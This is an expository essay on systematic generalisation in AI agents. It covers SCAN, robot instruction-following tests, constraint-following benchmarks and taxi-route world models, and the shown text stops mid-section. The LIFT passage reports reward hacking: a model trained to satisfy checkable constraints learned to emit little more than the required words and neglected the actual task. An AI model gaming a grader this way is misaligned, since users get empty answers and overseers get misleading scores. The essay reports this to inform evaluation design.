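# Why systematic generalisation matters for trusting AI agents in new situations

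## Following a rule and recalling an instruction

Systematic generalisation means handling new combinations of known parts correctly because one has learned the rule for combining them. Someone who has fetched a cup from the kitchen and a book from the study can fetch a book from the kitchen the first time they are asked. This ability matters because people now give instructions to AI *agents*, systems that carry out instructions by taking a series of actions in an environment. A program that edits files and sends messages and a robot that sorts parcels are both agents. No developer can train an agent on every instruction it will receive. Its training examples come from a *training distribution*, which is a range of situations and instructions and how often each occurs. A situation or instruction that is rare or absent in this distribution is *out-of-distribution*.

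An agent can do well in training without having learned the rule. It may instead have *memorised instructions* that it can carry out only in a form identical or close to the one it was trained on. An observer cannot tell the difference as long as the instructions stay familiar. Developers usually check with a *held-out test*, which uses cases they kept out of training and development. How much the test reveals depends heavily on which cases they keep out.

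### Systematicity

The distinction predates the technology. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this property *systematicity*, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences is tied to the ability to understand certain others.

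Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A traveller who learns English from an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. However large the book is, the traveller can learn any one page without the others, and no native speaker knows English that way. Their explanation was that sentences have parts. If "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases, and "loves" takes a noun phrase on either side, then a speaker who knows this can form all four possible sentences, including "John loves John".

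Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the point with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could store these as a list, which is probably the most efficient method for a language this small. But a list doesn't explain why it should have four entries rather than three.

Fodor and Pylyshyn aimed the argument at neural networks, which learn by adjusting numerical connections and need not represent "John" or "loves" as separate items. They accepted that a network might behave systematically, but objected that nothing in its design guarantees it. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between systematic behaviour and the structured internal representations that would explain it, and they observe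 that most modern tests measure only the behaviour. Systematic behaviour can satisfy someone who only wants the right action today, but it isn't sufficient grounds for expecting the right action on a sentence nobody has tried.

Reusable parts alone do not provide those grounds. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a reply by the philosopher Aizawa, who imagined a machine that builds sentences from separate symbols for John, Mary and "loves". Its program lets it write "John loves Mary" but forbids "Mary loves John". The machine has every part it needs for the second sentence, but its rules make it unsystematic.

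### The SCAN commands

Thirty years later, Lake and Baroni (2018) studied the question experimentally in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their test, SCAN, uses a small command language with 13 words. The learner must translate each command into a sequence drawn from six actions: WALK, RUN, LOOK, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). Every command has exactly one correct translation.

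| Word | What it does | Sample command | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | turn, then act | jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| opposite | turn twice, then act | jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| around | turn and act, four times over | jump around left | LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP |
| thrice | repeat three times | walk thrice | WALK WALK WALK |
| and | first phrase, then second | run and walk | RUN WALK |
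| after | second phrase, then first | run after walk | WALK RUN |

Longer commands follow from the same rules. In "jump opposite left after walk twice", the word "after" splits the command in two and puts the second phrase first. "Walk twice" gives WALK WALK and "jump opposite left" gives LTURN LTURN JUMP, so the answer is WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP. In Lake and Baroni's notation, where double brackets mean "the actions for", the rule for "after" is ⟦x₁ after x₂⟧ = ⟦x₂⟧ ⟦x₁⟧, and the rule for "twice" is ⟦x twice⟧ = ⟦x⟧ ⟦x⟧. These are rules rather than entries in a list because x can stand for any suitable phrase.

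The language has 34 basic phrases: the four bare verbs, ten phrases with a plain direction (such as "jump left" or "turn right"), ten with "opposite" and ten with "around". Each can be used alone or with "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. A command is one of these 102 phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 possible commands.

Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and were then standard in machine translation. They divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways, known as *splits*. The scores below are the best any variant reached on each split, averaged over five runs.

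| Split | What the network never meets in training | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Turn left | "turn left" combined with any other word | 90.3% |
| Length | any command that needs more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Jump | "jump" combined with any other word | 1.2% |

The same kinds of network, trained and tested on the same language, score 99.8% on the random split and 1.2% on the jump split. The random split's training set covers the language densely. Even when Lake and Baroni cut training to 2% of the commands, every test phrase without "and" or "after" had already appeared in training, about eight times on average. So the random split mostly tests new pairings of familiar phrases. In the jump split's training set, "jump" appears only as a one-word command, though that command makes up about a tenth of all training presentations. The network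 also trains on "walk twice", "run around left" and the other commands without "jump". It is then tested on all 7,706 other commands that contain "jump".

The network did much better on "turn left" because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left". Its training therefore included LTURN in longer sequences, but never JUMP alongside other actions.

One can object that the jump test is unfair because, as Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) note in *Jump to better conclusions*, nothing in the training data indicates that "jump" is a verb like "walk". A learner that treats it as a one-off has not made a logical mistake. Lake and Baroni had anticipated this and added a few composed examples, such as "jump twice", to training. The score on the remaining jump commands rose to 38.3% with 8 examples, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. Bastings and colleagues,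 with better-tuned networks, got 58.2% from a single added example and 99.6% from 32. These large gains from few examples support the objection. But a learner with the rule for "twice" would move from failure to success in one step once it had evidence that "jump" is a verb, whereas the networks improved gradually as examples were added. It also matters little to the person who gave the command that the agent's misreading was logically permissible.

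Later models do far better on some versions of the test. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, measured 3.4% on the jump split for a standard Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and 43.0% after they altered its attention mechanism. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model from the GPT-3 family split each command into smaller ones and solve them in turn. It scored 99.7% on the length split, against 16.2% with a prompt that gave the same worked examples without the splitting step. The result is strong evidence that a model can apply rules it has just seen to longer commands. But because the examples covered the meaning of every SCAN word and included "jump left", it doesn't show whether a model can work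 out "jump twice" from "jump" alone.

Size and general training do not by themselves guarantee systematic generalisation. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two open language models with seven to eight billion parameters on SCAN and got 12 to 23% on the length split and 69 to 79% on "turn left", depending on the model and the training method. Researchers now test frontier models on richer tasks. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra written route instructions and a camera view inside simulated buildings. Without any navigation training, it succeeded on up to 81.3% of 100 episodes, 9.2 points above the best published result for a system trained on the task, though the trained systems' scores came from a larger set of episodes. The result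 shows remarkable skill, but not how much of that skill comes from following rules, because nobody outside OpenAI can say which combinations the model's training contained.

### Two imaginary agents

Two hypothetical agents illustrate the difference. Both train on every SCAN command that lacks "jump" and needs at most 22 actions, plus "jump" by itself. The *rule agent* stores a meaning for each verb and the rules for the other words. The *lookup agent* stores a table with one row per training command. Given a command outside its table, it performs the stored command of the same length that differs in the fewest words, breaking ties alphabetically.

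On the training commands both agents score 100%. On these three they part:

| Command | Rule agent | Lookup agent |
|---|---|---|
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP | LOOK LOOK (from "look twice") |
| walk after jump | JUMP WALK | LOOK WALK (from "walk after look") |
| walk around left thrice | LTURN WALK, twelve times | LTURN, twelve times (from "turn around left thrice") |

A different fallback would give different errors, but when a lookup agent of this type gets an instruction that isn't in its table, it would still do something fluent and wrong rather than stall. In the last case, it spins on the spot three times without taking a step.

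### Three kinds of novelty

A situation can be new in at least three ways, and an agent may handle one but fail at another. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) separately test two of these, recombining known parts and going beyond the lengths seen in training.

**New combinations of known parts**, such as "jump twice", test systematicity to different degrees. Vegner and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher Robert Hadley: *weak* systematicity means handling new sentences whose words all appear in positions they held in training, and *strong* systematicity means handling a word in a position it never held. They suspect that SCAN's random split tests only the weak form, whereas the jump split aims to test the strong form, except for nested clauses.

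A new situation can involve **known parts beyond the trained range**, such as a longer command, more objects or a heavier load. The only thing new to the two agents in "Walk around left thrice" is that it needs 24 actions. Success on new combinations does not guarantee success on longer commands. *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) lists a network that scored 99.95% on the jump split and 16.64% on the length split.

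"Crawl twice" contains a word that neither agent has seen. Fodor and Pylyshyn were clear that vocabulary is not systematic. Learning that "cat" refers to cats doesn't teach anyone what "deciduous conifer" refers to. The rule agent still has an advantage, because one definition of "crawl" would let it follow every command that contains the word, while the lookup agent would need a new row for each command.

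Systematic generalisation gives grounds to expect success on new combinations of familiar parts. It only sometimes does so beyond the trained range, because a correct rule can run into some other limit. Lake and Baroni's networks often ended their answers too early. When the experimenters forced the answers to the right length, the best score on the length split rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so stopping early explained much of the failure, but not all of it. In a physical task, the rule itself may no longer work. For example, a grip that works for a full cup may crush an empty one. An agent with perfect rules also still needs a definition, an example or someone to ask when it meets a new part.

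### Real models mix the two

Pure lookup and pure rule-following are the ends of a scale. An agent between them might store SCAN's phrases whole and have rules only for "and" and "after". It would score close to 100% on the random split. On the jump split, it could handle "jump and walk left" but not "jump left", and the grammar implies that it would get 326 of the 7,706 commands right, about 4%.

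Actual networks don't always fit neatly into either rule-following or recall. One of Lake and Baroni's networks, which was nearly perfect on the "turn left" split, correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to name a rule that would produce this pattern, and plain recall would not produce it because both commands were new.

Two studies from 2026 examine such a mixture in detail, in a kind of network that Lake and Baroni introduced in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The network receives a few phrases from an invented language with their translations, and must then translate new phrases. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained the network and confirmed a score of 95.2% on the standard test. They also found that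 178 of the test's 200 invented languages used a combination of rule forms that had appeared in training. When they changed the structure, accuracy fell. It was 98.4% on two-word phrases, 64.5% on eight-word phrases, and 16.3% on nine-word phrases, which were one word longer than any in training. The network could also translate both parts of a two-rule chain correctly and still fail on the whole chain.

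Goodale and Mascarenhas found that Lake and Baroni's own version could learn a word meaning "repeat this" for any number of repetitions from two to eight, but not for nine, and not for one, which only requires a copy. When they left rules of length four out of training, the network could not reliably handle rules of that length. They also tested 100 random phrases, each under every assignment of words to colours, which would make no difference to a person who had grasped the rules. The network was right every time on 51 phrases, wrong every time on 25 and inconsistent on the other 24.

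These are small networks trained for one task, so we can learn little about a frontier model from exactly where they fail. But with other models, too, it is hard to tell from correct answers whether the model has learned a rule. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that large language models can also answer unseen benchmark questions using memorised fragments or accidental correlations.

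### Reliability, predictability and safety assurance

An agent's place on this scale bears on its reliability, its predictability and the assurance of its safety. *Reliability* is how dependably the agent does what it should, across repeated runs and changed conditions. The lookup agent could perform "walk twice" correctly ten thousand times, and that record would not show whether it could perform "jump twice". *Predictability* is how well people, or the agent itself, can tell in advance where it will succeed and fail. Agents at both extremes are fairly predictable, since anyone with the rules or the table can work out what will happen. Agents in between are harder to predict, because no short description covers a network that gets "turn left twice" right at the end of a command but gets "turn left" wrong. *Safety assurance* is the work of giving justified confidence, before and during use,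 that a system will be acceptably safe. An assessor could test all 20,910 SCAN commands, but there is no such list of the instructions that an office assistant or a household robot may receive, so the assessor must test a sample and argue from it to the rest. That argument needs a premise about how the agent treats instructions nobody has tried, and a high score on familiar ones does not provide it.

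## How agents pass tests without following the instruction

The imaginary lookup agent had to read each command to find it in its table, but some agents do well without reading the instruction at all. Suppose a robot trains in a kitchen where every scene with a mug and a rack comes with the instruction "hang the mug on the rack". The robot can earn full marks by ignoring the words and hanging up the mug whenever it sees the rack. The rack is a *shortcut*, a cue that lets the agent choose the right action in training without learning the rule the developers intended. The problem appears only when someone asks the robot to put the mug in the sink and it hangs the mug on the rack instead.

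### When the scene gives the task away

*APT* (2026) sets out in a few lines why training permits this. Write *a* for the action, *v* for the camera image and *ℓ* for the instruction. The entropy H(ℓ | v) is the average uncertainty about the instruction that remains for someone who has seen the image. Suppose the image nearly settles the instruction, so that this uncertainty is at most some small number ε. Then

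H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε

The left-hand side is how much the instruction reduces uncertainty about the right action. It equals the second expression because mutual information is symmetric. That expression is H(ℓ | v) minus a term that cannot be negative, so the instruction can reduce the uncertainty by at most ε. Training penalises the agent for predicting the demonstrated actions badly, and the lowest possible penalty is the entropy of the action given the inputs the agent uses. An agent that ignores the instruction can therefore get within ε of the lowest penalty possible for one that reads it. If each scene always comes with the same instruction, ε is zero and reading the instruction does not lower the penalty.

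The inequality shows only that taking the shortcut barely reduces the agent's performance. To explain why training would find the shortcut, *APT* adds that a rule based on the image alone is simpler than one that also uses the words, and that training tends to produce the simpler solution.

Older evidence indicates that robots rely on the words of an instruction less than their scores suggest. *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) used simulated tabletop tasks whose instructions mix words with pictures of the objects. At the easiest level, one model succeeded 82.7% of the time with the real words, 56.7% with random words in their place, and 50.8% with random characters. The pictures stayed in place and still identified the objects, so the model was not working from the scene alone, but it often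 completed the task without words such as "put" and "onto".

### Scene entropy

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, built a robot test that removes this shortcut from the training data. They measure how far a scene gives away its task with a quantity called *scene entropy*:

H_scene = H(T | S) = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

T is the training task. S is the starting scene, described by its objects and their possible positions, but not by the instruction or the goal. The share of training demonstrations that start from scene s is p(s), and p(t | s) is the share of those that show task t. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, the formula simplifies to Σₛ (Kₛ / K) log₂ Kₛ, where K is the total number of tasks and Kₛ is the number that share scene s.

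RoboFollow has 75 training tasks. Four groups of 16 tasks each share a scene, as do one group of 7 and one group of 4. Since log₂ 16 = 4, log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807 and log₂ 4 = 2, the scene entropy is

(64/75) × 4 + (7/75) × 2.807 + (4/75) × 2 = 3.413 + 0.262 + 0.107 = 3.782 bits

This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 14 equally likely tasks. Using the same method, Guo and colleagues get an average of 0.880 bits for LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks, which is equivalent to fewer than two equally likely tasks. The average hides large differences between LIBERO's four suites. The Spatial and Object suites have a scene entropy of exactly 0, so the scene alone determines the task. The Long suite has 0.200 bits. The Goal suite has 3.322 bits, the value for ten tasks in a single scene, which is close to RoboFollow's value.

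High scene entropy forces an agent to use the instruction during training, but the agent can do so without understanding it. If one scene is paired with 16 instructions, the agent can treat them as 16 labels and memorise a movement for each. A tester has to change the scene or the wording as well to find out whether the agent has done this.

### Moving the objects and recombining the words

RoboFollow makes these changes at four levels. The examples below come from its spatial-relations tasks, in which a simulated two-armed robot has to pick up one of several similar blocks.

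| Level | Layout | Instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | as in training | as in training | the block to the right of the red ball |
| L1 | objects change places | as in training | the same words, after the red and green balls have changed places |
| L2 | as in training | new combination of known words | the block to the left of the red cylinder |
| L3 | objects change places | new combination of known words | the block to the right of the green ball |

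In the L2 example, the robot has to pick up the same block as at L0. Its training included "left" and "red cylinder", but never together. Every level requires a movement that the robot practised in training, so an unfamiliar movement cannot explain a failure.

Guo and colleagues also divide each task into up to three stages and give two separate scores for them. The *Intent Score* measures whether the robot goes for the right object, place or route, and the *Execution Score* measures whether it completes the physical step. A robot that reaches for the correct block and drops it earns credit for intent but not for execution. One that handles the wrong block loses intent credit, even if the table happens to look right at the end. A fifth of the marks depend on the robot stopping once it has finished.

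They tested nine robot models after fine-tuning them on 3,750 demonstrations, 50 for each task. Seven were *vision-language-action models*, which developers make by taking a model that already connects images with text and training it to output arm movements. The other two also predict how the scene will change. The highest average belonged to π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. Its Intent Scores, in per cent, were:

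| Type of task | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| Object attributes, such as colour and size | 100.0 | 77.5 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| Route and final orientation | 85.0 | 66.9 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Simple logic, such as "if" and "not" | 84.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 22.9 |

Its predecessor, π0, did almost as well on the spatial tasks at L0, with 98.2, and scored 0.0 once the objects had changed places.

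A control with an empty instruction shows that π0.5 uses the words and doesn't just guess the task from the image. Without words, its Intent Score on the spatial tasks at L0 fell from 99.1 to 16.0, and it completed 6.3% of them, which is what a robot would get by doing the same one of the 16 tasks every time. But when the same words come with a new layout, π0.5 goes wrong more often than not. Guo and colleagues conclude that these models treat an instruction as a shallow label for a task, and the two results together support that conclusion. So do the object-attribute tasks at L2, where π0.5 scored 23.1 without the instruction and 32.4 with it, so the new wording raised the score by only about nine points.

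### Attempts to close the gap

Guo and colleagues then tried four remedies on only the 16 object-attribute tasks. The first was a component that understands images better. After fine-tuning, the image-and-text part of π0.5 answered 3 of 20 questions about the scene correctly, while Qwen3-VL-4B, a stronger model, answered 19. But a robot built on Qwen3-VL-4B had an Intent Score of 67.9 at L0 and 6.3 at L1. The second remedy mixed questions about images into that robot's training to preserve what the model had already learned. None of three versions scored above 3.5 at L1. LangForce, a training method meant to tie actions more closely to words, scored 6.3.

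The fourth remedy, *classifier-free guidance*, works while the robot is acting. It compares the movements the model would make with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference. This lowered π0.5's score at L0 from 93.6 to 55.9, and a stronger setting lowered it to 43.6.

The result for Qwen3-VL-4B suggests that good vision alone is not enough. The comparison with π0.5 isn't clean, because the robot using Qwen3-VL-4B also had a different component for producing movements and did much worse on the trained tasks. Guo and colleagues also doubled π0.5's training demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task, which raised its scores at every level but left a gap of about 55 points between L0 and L2.

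The training set of 75 tasks in six starting scenes may be too narrow to learn from. Guo and colleagues mention that Physical Intelligence reports better instruction following for a later model, π0.7, which had more varied data and richer context. They did not test π0.7, and it was trained and assessed under different conditions, so the two findings are compatible. Their own experiments varied the number of demonstrations, the paraphrases and the length of training, but not the number of layouts. If a fixed layout makes the shortcut possible, they left out the most promising kind of variety. RoboFollow is therefore good evidence about robots fine-tuned on a narrow set of scenes, which is a common way to prepare a robot for a job, but weak evidence about what these models could learn.

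A small pilot with π0.5 on a real robot gave results consistent with the simulation. The robot succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts on eight trained instructions and in 6 of 40 on eight held-out ones with the same objects. Stacking one object on another was harder than picking one up, and it made up half of the trained instructions but only a quarter of the held-out ones, so the mix of tasks should have favoured the held-out set. The gap also appeared within each type of task. For picking up, the robot succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on trained instructions and 6 of 30 on held-out ones. For stacking, it succeeded in 6 of 20 and 0 of 10.

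The robot failed all five times it was asked for the red cube, and once went for the blue cube instead. It picked up "the larger red object" in all five attempts but never picked up "the larger cylinder". Both phrases describe the same object in the simulated scene. If the real objects matched the simulated ones, the robot failed to find an object under one description that it reliably picked up under another. The two failed stacking instructions are harder to interpret because both involve the blue cylinder, which the robot picked up only once in five attempts even when it had trained on the instruction to do so.

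### Looking at one place and reaching for another

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish between ignoring an instruction's words and using them as a label in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They tested six vision-language-action models on tasks from LIBERO's Object suite, where the scene entropy is zero. They recorded where the gripper first closed instead of counting completed tasks.

When Zhang and colleagues swapped the requested object with another one, five of the six models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training. Both the familiar scene and the familiar instruction pointed there, so either could have guided the arm. To separate the two, the researchers also kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three models, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA, still went to the location from the scene's original task. The researchers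 call this a *scene shortcut*. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scene. In this *instruction shortcut*, the words affect where the arm goes, but they trigger a remembered location instead of directing the arm to the object in view.

π0.5 had the information it needed. It uses *attention*, weights that determine how strongly one part of the input affects the processing of another. When the experimenters moved an object, the attention from its name shifted to its new position in the image, but the arm still mostly went to the old position.

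To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement. In the image route, the object's name picks out a location in the image, which then guides the arm. The direct route goes straight from the words to the movement. With both routes open, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. It never did so with the image route blocked, but did so 64 times with the direct route blocked. The model was already using the image, but the direct route usually overrode it.

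In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts even with the direct route blocked. When the object is in its usual place, both routes lead π0.5 to it, so no test on familiar scenes can show which one determines its actions.

Zhang and colleagues used this to build a correction that needs no further training. It strengthens the image route and subtracts the direct one at every step of generating a movement. On scenes with moved objects, π0.5 reached the right object 52.6% of the time instead of 22.0%, and completed 40.8% of tasks instead of 16.6%. The existence of two routes also suggests why classifier-free guidance failed on RoboFollow. That method compares the model with and without the whole instruction, which strengthens both routes, including the one that causes the error. It may also have failed for the reason Guo and colleagues give, which is that a model without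 an instruction can only guess among 16 tasks, so the comparison is mostly noise.

### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

Language models can pass a test by learning the format of its requests. IFEval, a test from 2023, checks whether a model obeys constraints on its answer, such as using a certain word at least three times. The test is popular and easy to run because a short program can check each constraint. But it has only 25 constraint templates, and developers often generate training examples from the same templates. A model can then score well by learning to handle those 25 templates, without being good at following constraints in general.

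Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues tested this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) with IFBench, which has 58 new constraint templates but otherwise works like IFEval. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench before any training aimed at the new test. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

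Some of this gap comes from difficulty rather than novelty. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose challenging constraints, such as keeping two statements for every question throughout an answer. That is harder than repeating a word three times, even for a model that has practised both. The comparison shows that a high IFEval score was a poor guide to performance on other constraints, but it cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

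In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind IFBench, published newer results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.20 scored 82.9%, GPT-5.5 75.9%, and the leading Claude models between 54.3% and 58.6%. Ai2 wrote that IFBench had not saturated, meaning it still distinguished between strong models. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its combined index because it no longer distinguished between them well enough. The highest score in *IFBench Benchmark*, the firm's running list of results, is 83.3%, for Grok 4.3.

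The rise from below 50% to above 80% shows that models have improved on these 58 constraints, but it is less clear that they have become equally good at unfamiliar ones. IFBench has been public since July 2025, along with a set of training constraints designed to improve the same skills, so developers may have trained some models on similar constraints. Differences between developers suggest that IFBench scores depend on more than general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same score on the combined index in May, yet the Claude model scored about 20 points lower on IFBench.

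Newer tests still find weaknesses. *ComplexIF* (2026) spreads several constraints over a conversation, and each of seven open models scored only 46 to 67% as high on it as on IFBench. Conversation length, from 4 to 10 user turns, made no difference.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 models, none newer than mid-2026, write documents under constraints. In one version, each constraint applies to a single section. For example, the history section must be in German and use the word "tournament" three times. The strongest models nearly always met these constraints, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96. In the other version, the document has no sections, and every constraint applies to the whole answer. No model scored above 0.85 on these tasks, although they had far fewer constraints. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.65.

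The number of constraints doesn't explain the drop, because the drop remained for all but one of the models when Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with at most ten constraints. Clashing constraints could be part of the explanation. The program that wrote the tasks didn't check whether their constraints were compatible, and constraints that apply to the whole answer have more opportunity to conflict. The scores also depend partly on an AI judge that didn't always agree with human graders. But IFEval and IFBench use the whole-answer format, so these models are almost certainly familiar with it, and novelty probably doesn't explain their difficulty.

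In *LIFT*, Goldstein and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the training constraints released by Pyatkin and colleagues. A program rewarded the model for each constraint it satisfied, but nothing checked whether it had done the task. The model's IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 43.0%. Over the same period, its typical answer to other prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. Some answers contained little more than the words the constraints required. On AdvancedIF, where judges also assess content, its score fell slightly, from 39.2% to 37.4%.

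A model that is asked for a recipe and just repeats a required word three times has found the same kind of shortcut as the robot that hangs up the mug, except that it exploits the grading program instead of the scene. Pyatkin and colleagues noticed a milder form of the problem and proposed a second reward for general quality. When Goldstein and colleagues used a reward that also covered content, the answers did not collapse in this way, even with prompts in the same format. The two training sets still covered different topics, but the missing check on content is the most likely cause of the collapse.

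### Taxi routes and detours

Researchers can write out a street map in full, as they can SCAN's grammar, and check a model's routes against it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models only on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections, and each example gives a start, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "north-east". They trained one model on shortest routes and another on random walks, which reach the destination indirectly.

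Both models did very well on pairs of start and destination they had not seen, and 97% of the routes the shortest-route model produced were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with a random legal one and let the model continue from there. The table gives the share of routes that stayed on real streets and reached the destination.

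| Chance of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The model trained on shortest routes never had to track its position after a wrong turn, because those routes contain none, while random walks contain many. Variety may not explain the whole difference, however, because the random-walk model was also about 17 times larger and trained on about 30 times as many routes.

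Vafa and colleagues use an imaginary game to explain why the usual check, whether the next move is legal, missed the problem. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random still makes legal moves more than 99% of the time, because the columns are hardly ever full. A stricter check tests whether a model accepts the same onward moves after two different routes to the same intersection, as anyone with a map would. On this check, where a perfect map scores 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from learning the street map.

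Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) complicate this conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They found an accurate map inside the random-walk model and could identify nearly every intersection, along with the legal moves there, from the model's internal activity. When they changed the model's internal record of its position, its next move usually changed to match, so it was using the map. It went wrong because it lost track of where it was, mostly when it had made many moves and was still far from its destination, a situation that almost never occurred in training. Strengthening the signal for the current position removed much of the error.

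So the weakness detected by the check on two routes was real, but it was not the absence of a map. This explanation applies to the model that coped best with detours. The main analysis leaves out the shortest-route model, which broke down after a few wrong turns and may well have had no usable map. Network design also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on the taxi task from adding layers to the network, but almost none from widening it.

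### Misunderstanding or clumsiness

The robots, the constraint-following models and the taxi models all trained on examples in which following the instruction and taking a shortcut gave the same result. A robot could look for the object or go to where it usually was, a chatbot could do the task within the constraint or satisfy the constraint alone, and a taxi model could consult a map or continue a familiar route. Swapping the objects, judging the content of the chatbot's responses and adding detours revealed the difference, because the instruction and the shortcut then led to different actions. A test of whether an agent follows instructions needs some cases like these, since more cases like the training examples would not distinguish the two.

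A failure in such a case can still have more than one cause. A robot that doesn't deliver the right cup may have misunderstood which cup to fetch, or it may have picked up the right one and dropped it. The robot's first choice is usually the best evidence of which happened, so Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed. RoboFollow scores intent and execution separately for the same reason. After the objects had changed places in the spatial tasks, π0.5 scored 45.5 for intent and 43.8 for execution. It lost nearly all its points by choosing the wrong block, and seldom fumbled the right one. GR00T N1.6, a model from Nvidia, misunderstood some instructions and also handled objects clumsily, scoring 70.9 for intent and 51.2 for execution on trained object-attribute tasks.

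Comparing each failure with the same movement under a trained instruction helps identify the cause. If a robot can lift an object when given one phrase for it but not another, its grip is not the problem. If it fails with both phrases, as π0.5 might have done with the blue cylinder, the test shows little about whether it understood the instruction.

An agent may also have the right information and fail to act on it, which neither score can show. π0.5's attention located the moved object while its arm went elsewhere, and the random-walk model had a map but lost track of its position. Such failures look the same as a lack of information. Researchers could tell the difference only by intervening inside the network, which takes access that most users of a commercial agent don't have. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, since Zhang and colleagues improved π0.5 without teaching it anything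 new.

An agent that misunderstands an instruction but acts skilfully may leave a result that looks correct. Clumsiness is usually easier to notice, because it leaves a dropped cup or an unfinished job. In some RoboFollow tasks, the instruction is to move a slab to a certain place without passing over the red one. If the robot takes the forbidden route and sets the slab down neatly, it will pass a check of the final scene, and only a record of the route will show that it did not follow the instruction.

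## What kind of training prepares an agent for new combinations

An agent can keep using a shortcut if no training example penalises it for doing so, so the most direct remedy is to change the examples. Developers can also build some of a task's structure into the agent, or split a new task into pieces that the agent already handles. Each approach has worked in some experiments, and a small change in the data or the design often turned failure into success.

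### Varied experience in a simulated room

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The agent moved around a simulated 3D room, which it saw in first person, and received instructions such as "lift a pencil". Its network had only standard components, with nothing designed for combining words. In training it learned to find every object but to lift only some of them, and it then lifted the others almost without error. In a harder version it learned to lift every object but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray, and it then put the others in the right place more than 90% of the time.

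The word "not" was harder. The agent learned to find every object by name ("find a box"), but practised instructions with "not" ("find something that is not a box") for only some of them. Each room held two objects, so guessing would succeed half the time.

| Objects practised with "not" | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on "not" with other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
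| 100 | 91% | 78% |

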